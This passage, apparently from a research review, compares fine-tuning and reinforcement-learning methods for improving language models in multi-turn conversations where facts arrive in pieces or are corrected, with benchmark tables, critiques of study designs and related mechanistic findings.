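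*PivotOPD* (2026) trains an agent to avoid mistakes that change the course of an attempt, and to recover from them. To help prevent such a mistake, a frozen copy of the agent receives a hint about the right action at that point, and the agent learns to match the copy's probabilities. For the steps after a mistake, the copy receives hints about how to recover and writes new replies for the agent to learn from. The agent needs these replies because it may never recover by itself, and reinforcement learning can only favour behaviour that sometimes occurs. The method combines these two kinds of distillation with reinforcement learning on groups of attempts.

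### Limits on what these methods can teach

Self-distillation is unlikely to teach a model to solve problems that it fails even when they are given in a single message. Llama-3.2-3B reached 60.4% on sharded mathematics, close to its original score of 60.2% on the concatenated prompt, so it has little left to learn from the distillation target. RLSTA's verifier can reward answers that improve on the model's single-message ability, but its filter removes problems on which the complete prompt gives no advantage. A developer who wants to improve that ability still needs other training.

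The conversation methods also need a complete prompt that matches each training conversation. This is easy when researchers make the conversation by splitting up a benchmark problem. It is much harder with logs of real conversations, where the user may never state the whole task and may change what they want halfway through. A person or another model would have to reconstruct the request, and any error would become part of the training target. Context Preference Learning avoids this requirement but relies on the assumption that a shorter history leads to a better reply.

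The four main studies trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models have smaller gaps on some tasks, particularly code, so the same training may recover less performance on those tasks. Outside developers can't test these methods on closed models, because the training requires access to the weights.

The simulated users in the conversation studies supply every fact, and their corrections are always true. None of these studies tests whether training makes the models give up correct answers more easily when a user insists on a wrong one.

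## The methods compared on the same data

Most of the results so far come from different models, test problems and simulated users, so we can't rank the methods by their published scores. Three studies from 2026 each trained one or more models in several ways and gave every version the same test. Two of the three also introduced a new method, which the researchers had more reason to tune than its rivals.

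### Added facts and corrected facts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained four small models with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO and their own method, RLSTA. With every method, they trained the models only on the last reply in a stored conversation. For supervised fine-tuning, they took a correct reply to the complete prompt and put it at the end of the conversation for the model to imitate. For DPO, they used the same reply as the chosen one and the model's own wrong reply as the rejected one.

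The table gives accuracy on mathematics problems. The first figure in each cell is for conversations in which the user adds facts, and the second is for conversations in which the user corrects them.

| Model | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GRPO | RLSTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3 / 60.3 | 54.6 / 53.3 | 54.6 / 56.8 | 63.6 / 73.4 | 71.5 / 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8 / 66.9 | 74.0 / 69.4 | 63.3 / 52.2 | 80.3 / 83.6 | 85.7 / 82.2 |
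| Qwen3-4B | 77.2 / 81.4 | 82.6 / 80.9 | 78.4 / 80.1 | 83.9 / 88.2 | 90.3 / 89.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.0 / 58.5 | 56.8 / 51.9 | 55.9 / 36.8 | 60.8 / 62.0 | 64.9 / 64.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning helped all four models with added facts, and DPO helped three. On corrections, DPO made every model worse and supervised fine-tuning made three worse, though some of these losses are too small to mean much. The largest loss was in Llama-3.2-3B, where DPO lowered accuracy on corrections from 58.5% to 36.8% while raising accuracy on added facts by 8.9 points. Testing this model only on sharded conversations would have missed that loss.

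GRPO improved both scores for all four models and by itself produced much of RLSTA's gain. Its results on code, which the training data did not include, were less consistent. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 22.0% to 19.0%, while the other three models improved.

Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause of DPO's losses, because the right and wrong solutions to a corrected problem may share nearly all their wording. Chen, Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it can't account for the smaller losses after supervised fine-tuning, which has no rejected reply. A shortage of corrections in the training data doesn't explain DPO's losses, since corrections made up a fifth of the conversations for the Qwen models and a third for Llama, which lost the most.

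The table may also contain a mistake. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO have identical scores for Qwen2.5-3B on added facts, both in mathematics and in code, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

### Retests of CollabLLM and RLAAR

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tested CollabLLM, which rewards replies that lead to better conversations and so encourages the model to ask questions. In sharded conversations with a simulated user, it scored 43.3% on mathematics and 21.4% on code. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 44.3% and 22.3%, and RLSTA raised those scores to 65.4% and 30.9%.

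Wu and colleagues had found improvements on both kinds of task in their own tests, where the simulated user gives details when the model asks. In a sharded conversation, the user eventually supplies every fact without being asked, so a good question mostly affects the order of the facts. The retest suggests that learning to ask questions doesn't teach a model to combine scattered facts. It is weak evidence about conversations with users who would leave something out unless asked. RLSTA also had an advantage on mathematics, because it was trained on school problems split up the same way as the test problems.

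Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared their own results for RLSTA with published scores for RLAAR, which rewards both correct answers and abstention. They copied RLAAR's scores and those of the untrained Qwen2.5-7B from the paper by Li, Chen and colleagues, without testing RLAAR again. In their copy, the untrained model's ratio for code is swapped with its ratio for database queries, so the table below uses the figures from the original paper. RLAAR's ratios divide the multi-turn score by the score on the concatenated prompt, while RLSTA's divide it by the score on a single message that merges the user's facts.

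| Task | Untrained | RLAAR | RLSTA | RLSTA, told to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 72.8 | 95.0 | 100.1 | 98.8 |
| Tool calls | 36.5 | 53.0 | 68.8 | 70.2 |
| Database queries | 52.5 | 87.3 | 69.1 | 76.2 |
| Python functions | 56.4 | 70.2 | 59.6 | 64.2 |
| Average | 54.6 | 76.4 | 74.4 | 77.3 |

With the figures from before training in the right places, RLSTA's improvement on code shrinks from 7.1 points to 3.2. Because each team ran its own test, the averages are too close to show which of the two methods is better.

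The methods differ more clearly in their accuracies than in the ratios calculated from them. On code, the two teams measured nearly the same accuracy before training, 31.0% and 31.2%. RLAAR raised it to 41.2% and RLSTA to 35.0%, as we might expect, since RLAAR trained on 1,000 programming problems and RLSTA on none. RLAAR also led on database queries, which is more interesting because neither method trained on them, though practice with programming may help there too.

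### MAIGO and its rivals

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues compared MAIGO with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and RLSTA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately for each of four tasks, with 100 updates per run, and averaged the results of four runs. They did not include DPO, and they did not test corrections.

| Training | Mathematics | Tool calls | Database queries | Python functions | Sharded average | Full-prompt average |
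|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 17.8 | 42.2 | 80.6 | 52.8 | 79.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 18.2 | 44.1 | 77.7 | 53.0 | 77.5 |
| GRPO | 73.2 | 21.5 | 42.5 | 83.5 | 55.2 | 79.0 |
| RLSTA | 77.0 | 24.5 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 57.6 | 79.4 |
| MAIGO | 82.5 | 46.8 | 50.0 | 85.2 | 66.1 | 78.6 |

MAIGO had the best sharded score on every task. Its average lead over RLSTA was 8.5 points, but most of that came from tool calls. On the other three tasks, MAIGO averaged 72.6% and RLSTA 68.7%. MAIGO also led on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, where the sharded average was 43.5% before training, 47.9% after RLSTA and 58.2% after MAIGO.

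Supervised fine-tuning raised the average sharded score by only 0.2 points. The multi-turn ratio, which is the sharded score divided by the full-prompt score, rose from 66.5% to 68.4%, almost entirely because the full-prompt score fell. On Qwen2.5-3B, the ratio rose by 2.4 points even though the sharded score fell slightly.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues used a language model to extract the answer from each mathematics reply, which could have favoured replies in a certain format. To check this, they scored one set of replies directly with a program. MAIGO's lead over the untrained model was then 16.9 points, against 12.2 under the usual procedure, so the extraction model had not inflated the lead.

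However, the comparison with MAIGO may have been unfair to the other methods. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate only the reference answer, without any working. In Mia's case, the model would learn to write "$72" but not how to subtract the 12 free rolls. GRPO and RLSTA used a learning rate, which controls the size of each update, about a seventeenth of MAIGO's.

GRPO and RLSTA gained far less here than in the comparison by Chen, Zhang and colleagues. On sharded mathematics with the same model, GRPO gained 2.7 points compared with 16.5 in that study, and RLSTA gained 6.5 compared with 21.9. Too little training of the two methods here could explain part of the gap, as could other differences between the studies. MAIGO may well be the best of these methods for sharded conversations, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

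### TurnWise and the effect on other skills

In Graf and colleagues' *TurnWise*, by contrast, the last request in each test conversation is complete in itself, so a model could answer it well without using the earlier turns.

GPT-4.1 compares the final reply with the model's own reply to the same request sent alone. It also compares the final reply with GPT-4's reply to that request, adjusting for length. In the first comparison, GPT-5 Chat's final reply won only 40.2% of the time. Qwen3-8B's won 53.2% of the time, so Qwen3-8B seems to have benefited slightly from the conversation.

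The researchers trained Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 extra conversations, some with a language model playing the user. To see whether the turns after the first mattered, they also trained on only the first turn of the same conversations. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Training | Wins against own single-message reply | Wins against GPT-4 | IFEval | MMLU |
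|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 30.1 | 10.0 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| More supervised fine-tuning on the conversations | 41.9 | 20.7 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| The same, first turns only | 40.2 | 16.9 | 73.0 | 59.7 |
| DPO on the usual data | 35.0 | 37.4 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| DPO with the conversations added | 40.9 | 38.7 | 83.2 | 68.1 |
| The same, first turns only | 38.9 | 38.6 | 83.4 | 68.0 |

As before, the conversations helped with both kinds of training, but only supervised fine-tuning lowered the other scores. Graf and colleagues therefore recommend preference training, or using a stronger model to write the supervised examples.

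But the two halves of the table have different baselines. The supervised runs further trained a finished model on the new conversations alone. The DPO runs added the new conversations to the usual preference data, where they made up a small share of the total, in some cases less than 5%, and the baseline had already trained on the rest. That large general dataset could have kept the other skills from getting worse. A fairer test would mix the same conversations into Olmo's original supervised data and repeat the supervised stage.

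Longer conversations did not cause the lower scores after supervised fine-tuning, because training on first turns alone lowered MMLU at least as much and IFEval about as much. Training on first turns also produced most of the improvement in the first column, 10.1 of the 11.8 points for supervised fine-tuning and 3.9 of the 5.9 for DPO, so much of the benefit came from more chat data of any kind.

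The extra turns look more useful in the comparison with GPT-4. After DPO on first turns only, the model's win rate on single messages rose from 42.8% to 50.1%, but its win rate at the end of a conversation rose by only 1.2 points, so the gap between the two more than doubled. With 20,000 full conversations, the rates were 44.7% and 43.4%, a gap of only 1.3 points. Each result comes from one evaluation, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

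### Why the rankings differ

DPO made corrections worse in one study and seemed harmless in another. Supervised fine-tuning added ten points to Qwen2.5-7B's sharded mathematics score in one comparison and less than two in another. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies use the same method name for quite different training.

The content of the preference pairs matters a great deal. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) studies conversations in which the user adds, changes and withdraws formatting rules, such as a ban on commas. It measures relapse, the share of withdrawn rules that a reply still follows, excluding rules that replies often satisfy by chance. Llama-3.1-8B's relapse rate rose from 13.0% to 24.6% after supervised fine-tuning on its own successful replies. On familiar kinds of rule, the fine-tuned model correctly listed the active and withdrawn ones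 92% of the time, but it often followed the withdrawn ones anyway.

Varshney and Yadav then ran DPO for only 59 updates. In about 70% of the pairs, the model had written both replies, and the rejected one followed a withdrawn rule while the chosen one did not. Relapse fell to 9.4%. When the pairs instead contrasted obeying and breaking rules that still applied, relapse rose to 28.4%, because the model became more likely to follow rules in general. Swapping the labels on half the pairs left relapse at 24.2%, so further training alone did not explain the improvement.

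DPO can therefore teach a model to respond to a change if the pairs isolate the right mistake. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used less precise pairs, in which the chosen reply answered a different prompt and could differ from the rejected one in many irrelevant ways. The rules in *StateWise* are also easier to revise than a calculation, where a single changed number can affect every later step.

The task can even reverse the ranking of the methods. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tested whether models answer from a supplied text when it contradicts what they learned in training. DPO produced the largest gains, supervised fine-tuning moderate ones and GRPO very small ones. GRPO's lead on school mathematics may therefore not hold on other tasks, though this test did not involve conversation. Mathematics suits GRPO because a verifier can reward any correct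 solution, however the model words it.

GRPO's results also depend on which replies it trains. Chen, Zhang and colleagues applied it only to the last reply, so their comparison doesn't show what reinforcement learning over whole conversations would achieve. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained two Qwen models on whole sharded conversations, rewarding only the final answer. The untrained models lost between 19 and 65 points when the task arrived in pieces, and training with the full history recovered only part of that loss.

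A second version, in which the model replaced the history with a summary of at most 256 tokens and rewrote it at every turn, did 15 to 36 points better. The advantage remained when Luo and colleagues tested both versions with the full history, so both the algorithm and what a model reads during training can matter. However, they repeated the question at every turn, which makes their conversations easier in one respect than the usual sharded ones.

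The starting scores also differ between studies. Before any further training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.8% on sharded mathematics in the RLAAR paper, 63.8% in the RLSTA paper and 70.5% in the MAIGO paper. A ten-point difference between trained models from separate papers may therefore come entirely from differences in the tests.

### Requirements and risks

Computing time often decides which method a developer can try. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a study of information extraction, estimates how long each method takes to make three passes through the study's training data. Supervised fine-tuning takes about 11 hours on one H100 processor, and DPO takes about 33. GRPO takes 80 hours on two to four H100s, or roughly 15 to 29 times as much processor time as supervised fine-tuning.

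Training a model on its own current replies takes more compute than training on fixed data, but may do less damage to its other skills. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared methods that reached similar accuracy on science questions. The methods that trained on current replies changed the model's original behaviour less than supervised fine-tuning or SimPO, a preference method that used fixed pairs. This was true even of a version that learned only from correct replies, which suggests that using current replies matters more than penalising mistakes.

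*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found smaller drops in performance on other tasks after GRPO than after supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting when its examples were replies that a model had generated during reinforcement learning. A model's distance from the original correlated only moderately with how much it forgot (0.52).

The table brings these results together with those from the earlier sections. The last row covers RLSTA, Found in Conversation and MAIGO.

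| Kind of training | What it needs | What it can improve | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Good replies, preferably to histories that contain the model's own mistakes | Use of added facts and replies late in a conversation | Loss of other skills, weaker handling of corrections |
| DPO | Pairs that differ in the behaviour to be changed | Use of the history, asking questions, dropping withdrawn rules | Chosen replies becoming less likely, large losses on corrections if the pairs are poorly matched |
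| Reinforcement learning for correct answers | A verifier or reward model, many sampled replies and, for whole conversations, usually a simulated user | Accuracy with both added and corrected facts | High cost, rewards for lucky guesses |
| Rewards for asking or abstaining | Incomplete tasks or a simulated user, plus a way to score the outcome | Waiting until the user has supplied the facts | Needless questions, refusing solvable tasks, little practice with corrections |
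| Training towards the model's output from a cleaner input | A complete prompt that matches each conversation | Accuracy in sharded conversations and, with RLSTA, on corrections | Copying the model's single-message errors, ignoring useful earlier replies |

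## Whether the methods treat symptoms or causes

A higher score doesn't reveal what training has changed. If a model used to answer $96 to Mia's problem and now answers $72, it may have stopped guessing early, or it may still guess and have learned to drop the guess. Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that most existing training leaves the underlying fault in place:

1. Most failures over several turns come from contextual inertia, the model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning.
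2. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning rely on guidance from outside the model, such as example replies and rewards, so they bypass the inertia instead of correcting it.
3. Training a model to ask or abstain only keeps bad early replies out of the conversation. It doesn't help when the model has to answer first and the user then corrects it.
4. These methods therefore treat symptoms, and a cure has to act on the inertia itself.

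Experiments that delete or replace earlier replies support the claim about inertia on some tasks, but probably not the researchers' estimate that earlier replies account for 70% to 90% of failures. In their claim about outside guidance, the researchers confuse the source of a training signal with its effect. A verifier is outside the model, but its rewards change the model's weights, which may well make the model rely less on its earlier replies. RLSTA, the remedy that Chen, Zhang and colleagues propose, is also a form of fine-tuning, and its standard version uses a verifier both to select conversations and to reward answers. They also object that turn-level rewards, such as those in MT-PPO, take a lot of work to design, but this practical drawback doesn't affect whether the rewards correct the fault.

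### Three places to intervene

In a failure like Mia's, the model answers too early, its bad reply stays in the conversation history, and it relies on that reply when writing its final one. Training can target any of these three steps.

| What goes wrong | Training that acts on it |
|---|---|
| The model answers too early | ACT, ICPO, RLAAR, CollabLLM, the deferral stage of *Found in Conversation* |
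| A bad reply enters the history | MAIGO's middle loss, REFUEL |
| The model relies on the bad reply | RLSTA, SCoRe, planted mistakes, the distillation stage of *Found in Conversation*, MAIGO's answer loss, and supervised fine-tuning, DPO or GRPO on the last reply of a flawed conversation |

Reinforcement learning over whole conversations can act on all three, because a reward given at the end reinforces any behaviour that leads to a right answer. Supervised fine-tuning on clean dialogues gives the model examples of good early replies but no practice in recovering from bad ones.

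Training on different links can produce nearly the same score on a sharded test. Suppose again that the model asks how many rolls Mia sells in 10% of conversations and guesses in the rest, and that it reaches the correct answer, $72, in 80% of the conversations where it asks and 30% of those where it guesses. It then succeeds 35% of the time. If training makes it ask in 90% of conversations, the success rate rises to 75%, although the model recovers from a guess no more often than before. If training instead raises recovery after a guess from 30% to 70%, the success rate rises to 71%. Only the second model would be better prepared for a user who corrects a mistake, because it has learned to recover.

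Preventing the guess is still more than treating a symptom, because the guess helps cause the final error. When Li, Li and colleagues replaced single replies in failed conversations, at least one replacement led to a right answer in 76 of the 157 conversations on tasks with right-or-wrong answers. Each conversation had several chances to improve, which may inflate that count. But in a smaller comparison with unedited reruns, 57 of 219 replacements improved the score, 35 lowered it and 127 made no difference, which also suggests a real effect. Some errors therefore depend on a particular earlier reply, and a model that had not written that reply could have avoided them.

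### How much plain reinforcement learning achieves

The comparison by Chen, Zhang and colleagues contains evidence against their own claim about outside guidance. Their GRPO baseline uses no anchor reward, so we can calculate how much of RLSTA's improvement it achieves:

share = (GRPO score − untrained score) / (RLSTA score − untrained score)

Qwen2.5-3B's average score was 43.9 before training, 52.0 after GRPO and 57.2 after RLSTA, so GRPO's gain was 61% of RLSTA's (8.1 points out of 13.3). The average covers code with added facts as well as the two mathematics tests in the table.

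| Model | Average of all tests | Mathematics, added facts | Mathematics, corrected facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61% | 64% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | 75% | 109% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60% | 51% | 81% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75% | 77% | 64% |

Corrections should be the hardest test for a method that leaves inertia in place, because the model can't avoid the problem by waiting. Yet GRPO achieved most of RLSTA's gain on corrections, and slightly exceeded it for Qwen2.5-7B. Some of these shares are imprecise because the gains are small. Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, gained only 5.5 points from RLSTA on corrections. In Zheng, Zhu and colleagues' comparison for MAIGO, where both methods produced much smaller gains, GRPO achieved 50% of RLSTA's gain on average.

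The result applies to GRPO on stored conversations, where the model practises answering after a flawed history, which it doesn't do in ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems. GRPO may have improved the models' mathematics without making them rely less on earlier replies, and measuring accuracy alone can't distinguish these two effects.

### Measuring inertia after training

To show that RLSTA reduces inertia, Chen, Zhang and colleagues sorted conversations by whether the untrained model had ended with a right or a wrong answer. GPT-4o then rated how closely the model's last reply resembled the one before it. Before training, the resemblance was similar in both groups. After training, it stayed high where the untrained model had been right and fell where it had been wrong.

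Higher accuracy would probably produce much of this pattern by itself. If the history contains $96 and the trained model now answers $72, the last reply must differ from the earlier one. Any method that corrected the same answers might therefore lower the ratings similarly. The researchers report no ratings after supervised fine-tuning, DPO or GRPO, so they did not measure whether the methods they criticise leave inertia in place. GPT-4o's instructions also included the correct answer, which could have influenced its ratings.

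In one of their examples, a conversation about John's physical therapy, the model trained with RLSTA and the untrained model had the same history. The trained model ignored the unfounded assumption about insurance and answered correctly. Holding the history constant makes this the right kind of comparison, but it is a single example that the researchers chose.

There is better evidence that RLSTA teaches more than a particular style of answer. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off, then tested it with reasoning on. Its mathematics accuracy rose from 78.8% to 92.0% with added facts and from 86.8% to 94.1% with corrections. On code, which it had not trained on, accuracy rose from 62.8% to 79.0%. The training must have changed something fairly general, but these scores don't show whether it changed the model's reliance on earlier replies.

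### Where the charge is more convincing

The criticism that these methods treat symptoms applies more to DPO than to GRPO. DPO improved three of the four models on mathematics problems with added facts but made all four worse at handling corrections. If it had mainly reduced inertia, the tendency to stick to earlier reasoning, both scores should have risen. A better sharded score is therefore poor evidence of reduced inertia.

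The problem may lie more in the preference pairs than in DPO itself. In *StateWise*, training with the same loss made a model better or worse at dropping withdrawn rules, depending on what the pairs contrasted.

The objection to abstention is also reasonable for corrections, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues support it only with argument. They compared RLSTA with RLAAR and CollabLLM on added facts, not corrections. They accept that abstention can work when facts are missing, and suggest training models to choose between answering, asking and abstaining. RLSTA's average ratio rose when they told the model to abstain, so abstaining can still help a model that relies less on its earlier replies.

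Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, similarly distinguish preventing errors from recovering from them. They point out that clarifying questions can reduce misunderstandings but don't help once a mistake has become part of the conversation. Their method, Loci, repairs such mistakes without training. It represents the assistant's interpretation of each exchange as a constraint on what the user wants. For example, when a user asks for a flight no earlier than 6 p.m., the assistant might mistakenly record that the flight must leave before 6 p.m.

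When the user rejects the assistant's proposal, Loci estimates how likely each remaining flight is to be the one the user wants. It then scores each recorded constraint by the total probability of the flights that constraint rules out. Loci deletes constraints with high scores, asks the user to confirm those with moderate scores and keeps the rest. In free-form conversations across four domains, it needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns to recover than the best alternative. But it needs a list of possible goals, so it suits choosing a flight better than solving Mia's problem.

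Loci doesn't change the model's weights, so the model would presumably still rely on any bad interpretation that remained. But for a user who wants the right flight, removing the interpretation may be enough.

### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Several studies have examined what fine-tuning does inside a model. Those discussed here did not study multi-turn failure, so they bear only by analogy on the charge that the methods treat symptoms rather than causes.

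Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium write less toxic text. They concentrated on the model's multilayer perceptrons, components that each add up many stored vectors:

output = m₁ × v₁ + m₂ × v₂ + m₃ × v₃ + …

Some vectors in the model's weights make insults and swear words more likely, and how strongly they activate depends on the input. DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed these vectors. Instead, small changes across the model lowered their activations. The model kept the ability to write toxic text, and the researchers could bring the behaviour back by reactivating the vectors.

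Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found this explanation incomplete. In four models, they set the neurons most closely associated with toxicity to their post-DPO activations and left everything else as it was before training. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in these components, slightly more of which reduced toxicity than increased it. Changing the activations of four much larger groups of neurons reproduced at least 85% of the effect in every model. The two studies disagree about where DPO acts, but both found that it barely changes the stored vectors.

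Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, reached a similar conclusion with artificial tasks. Fine-tuning usually added a thin "wrapper" over existing abilities and rarely altered the abilities themselves. An ability that seemed lost came back after a few steps of further training on a task that needed it.

Training that stops a model from repeating $96 may work in the same way, suppressing a tendency that could return in an unfamiliar conversation or after more fine-tuning. This may be as true of RLSTA as of the other methods. Developers also shouldn't remove the tendency altogether, since a model has to use its earlier replies when a user refers back to them. The model should stop relying on a reply once the user's messages contradict it.

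More recent work compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports that studies mostly find fine-tuned models reusing mechanisms learned in pretraining, though the evidence for reinforcement learning is less settled. It cites one study in which reinforcement learning changed internal features less than supervised fine-tuning did, and another in which supervised fine-tuning disrupted groups of attention heads more than Dr. GRPO did. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines why reinforcement learning preserves existing mechanisms better. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares the features of models trained with each method to those of their base model.

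In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' comparison, supervised fine-tuning caused larger internal changes than GRPO but did worse on corrections. The amount of internal change is therefore a poor guide to whether training has fixed the fault.

### Wrong answers at successive stages of training

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, come closer to testing for inertia. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as a fake earlier answer attributed to the model or a user's remark like "I think the answer is B." They measured how often a model that could answer correctly switched to the wrong option.

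The same few attention heads accounted for most of the switches. In three models, Gupta and colleagues reversed 69% to 92% of the switches across four kinds of cue by resetting eight heads to the outputs they had without the cue. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. The heads seem to come from pretraining, since replacing their weights in a finished assistant with those from the pretrained model barely changed its behaviour.

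Post-training affected how strongly the cues worked. A pretrained Llama model fine-tuned on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a cue, followed cues in chat format as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. In 12 of 13 comparisons, the cues raised the probability of the wrong option more after a final stage of reinforcement learning with a verifier than they did in the same models after DPO.

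To find out why, they swapped attention patterns between the two versions in six middle layers. When the cue was an answer suggested by the user, the swap moved each version's sensitivity 61% to 73% of the way towards the other's. The final stage had apparently strengthened the cues' effect largely by changing attention in those layers.

This gives Chen, Zhang and colleagues some support, because ordinary post-training left an unwanted mechanism in place and strengthened its effect. It also shows that fine-tuning can change how much such a mechanism matters. Whether it strengthens or weakens the effect seems to depend on the training. Meta's own assistant, built from the same pretrained Llama model as one of the others, was clearly less sensitive to cues. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks may therefore strengthen a model's tendency to stick to earlier answers, while GRPO on flawed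 conversations weakens it, but nobody has compared the two directly.

The tests used multiple-choice questions, and the heads had only a modest effect when models wrote free-form answers. The main swap of attention patterns also used the user's suggestions rather than the fake earlier answers that most resemble Mia's $96.

Wan and colleagues measured attention in agents before and after Context Preference Learning, which uses the ordinary DPO loss. With the full history in context, Qwen3-8B's attention to matching positions in its earlier replies fell by 14.5% after training. Across the settings tested, this attention fell more than attention to earlier replies in general, so the agent had not simply learned to ignore its history. A standard loss can change an internal pattern associated with inertia, though nobody has shown that the pattern causes the errors.

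### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test would start with one model and train copies of it by each method on the same conversations. Every copy, and the untrained model, would then read identical histories containing the same wrong replies. In a second set of histories, neutral text would replace those replies. The harm done by a wrong reply is

harm = accuracy after the neutral reply − accuracy after the wrong reply

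Some invented results show why the neutral version is necessary:

| Model | After the neutral reply | After the wrong reply | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Has learned only to wait | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Has become better at mathematics | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| Relies less on earlier replies | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

The model that has become better at mathematics recovers from wrong replies more often than the untrained one, but a wrong reply still lowers its score by 50 points. The test would also need conversations in which the earlier reply is right, to detect models that have learned to reject whatever they wrote before. The user would add a fact in some conversations and correct one in others.

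Each copy should continue conversations it has written itself as well as ones with planted replies, because a model may handle another model's mistakes better than its own. This happened after supervised training in Kumar and colleagues' study of self-correction.

To measure how much a model relies internally on the wrong reply, researchers could let it read that reply but replace some of its internal vectors with those from the neutral version. If this makes $96 much less likely before training but has little effect afterwards, the wrong reply has lost influence inside the model. Researchers could then swap attention patterns between the trained and untrained copies to test whether changed attention explains the improvement.

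The internal measurements would have to cover several tasks. Li, Li and colleagues found that replacing a reply changed later hidden states clearly more when the replacement improved the result, but only on code. Blocking attention to the replaced reply gave a clear result only on tool calls. In *Geometry of Divergence*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) offer another possible measure, the cosine of the angle between successive changes in the hidden state at the end of each user message. A value near −1 means the state has reversed direction. Failed attempts had lower average values than successful ones in all six combinations of task and model, though the difference on sharded mathematics was only 0.047. They did not compare models before and after training.

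A last step, based on work by Jain and colleagues, would be to fine-tune the model briefly on unrelated data and measure the harm again. If the harm returned quickly, the original training had probably only suppressed the model's reliance on its earlier replies.

Researchers have already run parts of this test. Nam and colleagues' experiments with planted mistakes compared different kinds of training data but measured only the answers. In *Found in Conversation*, the trained model coped well with a user who gave false values and later corrected them. But the researchers report no result for the untrained model in these conversations, so we can't tell how much the training helped. The mistakes were also in the user's messages instead of the model's replies.

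Training a model to abstain would be treating symptoms rather than causes if planted replies harmed the model as much after training as before. That criticism would not apply to reinforcement learning if GRPO reduced both the harm and the internal influence of those replies about as much as RLSTA did.
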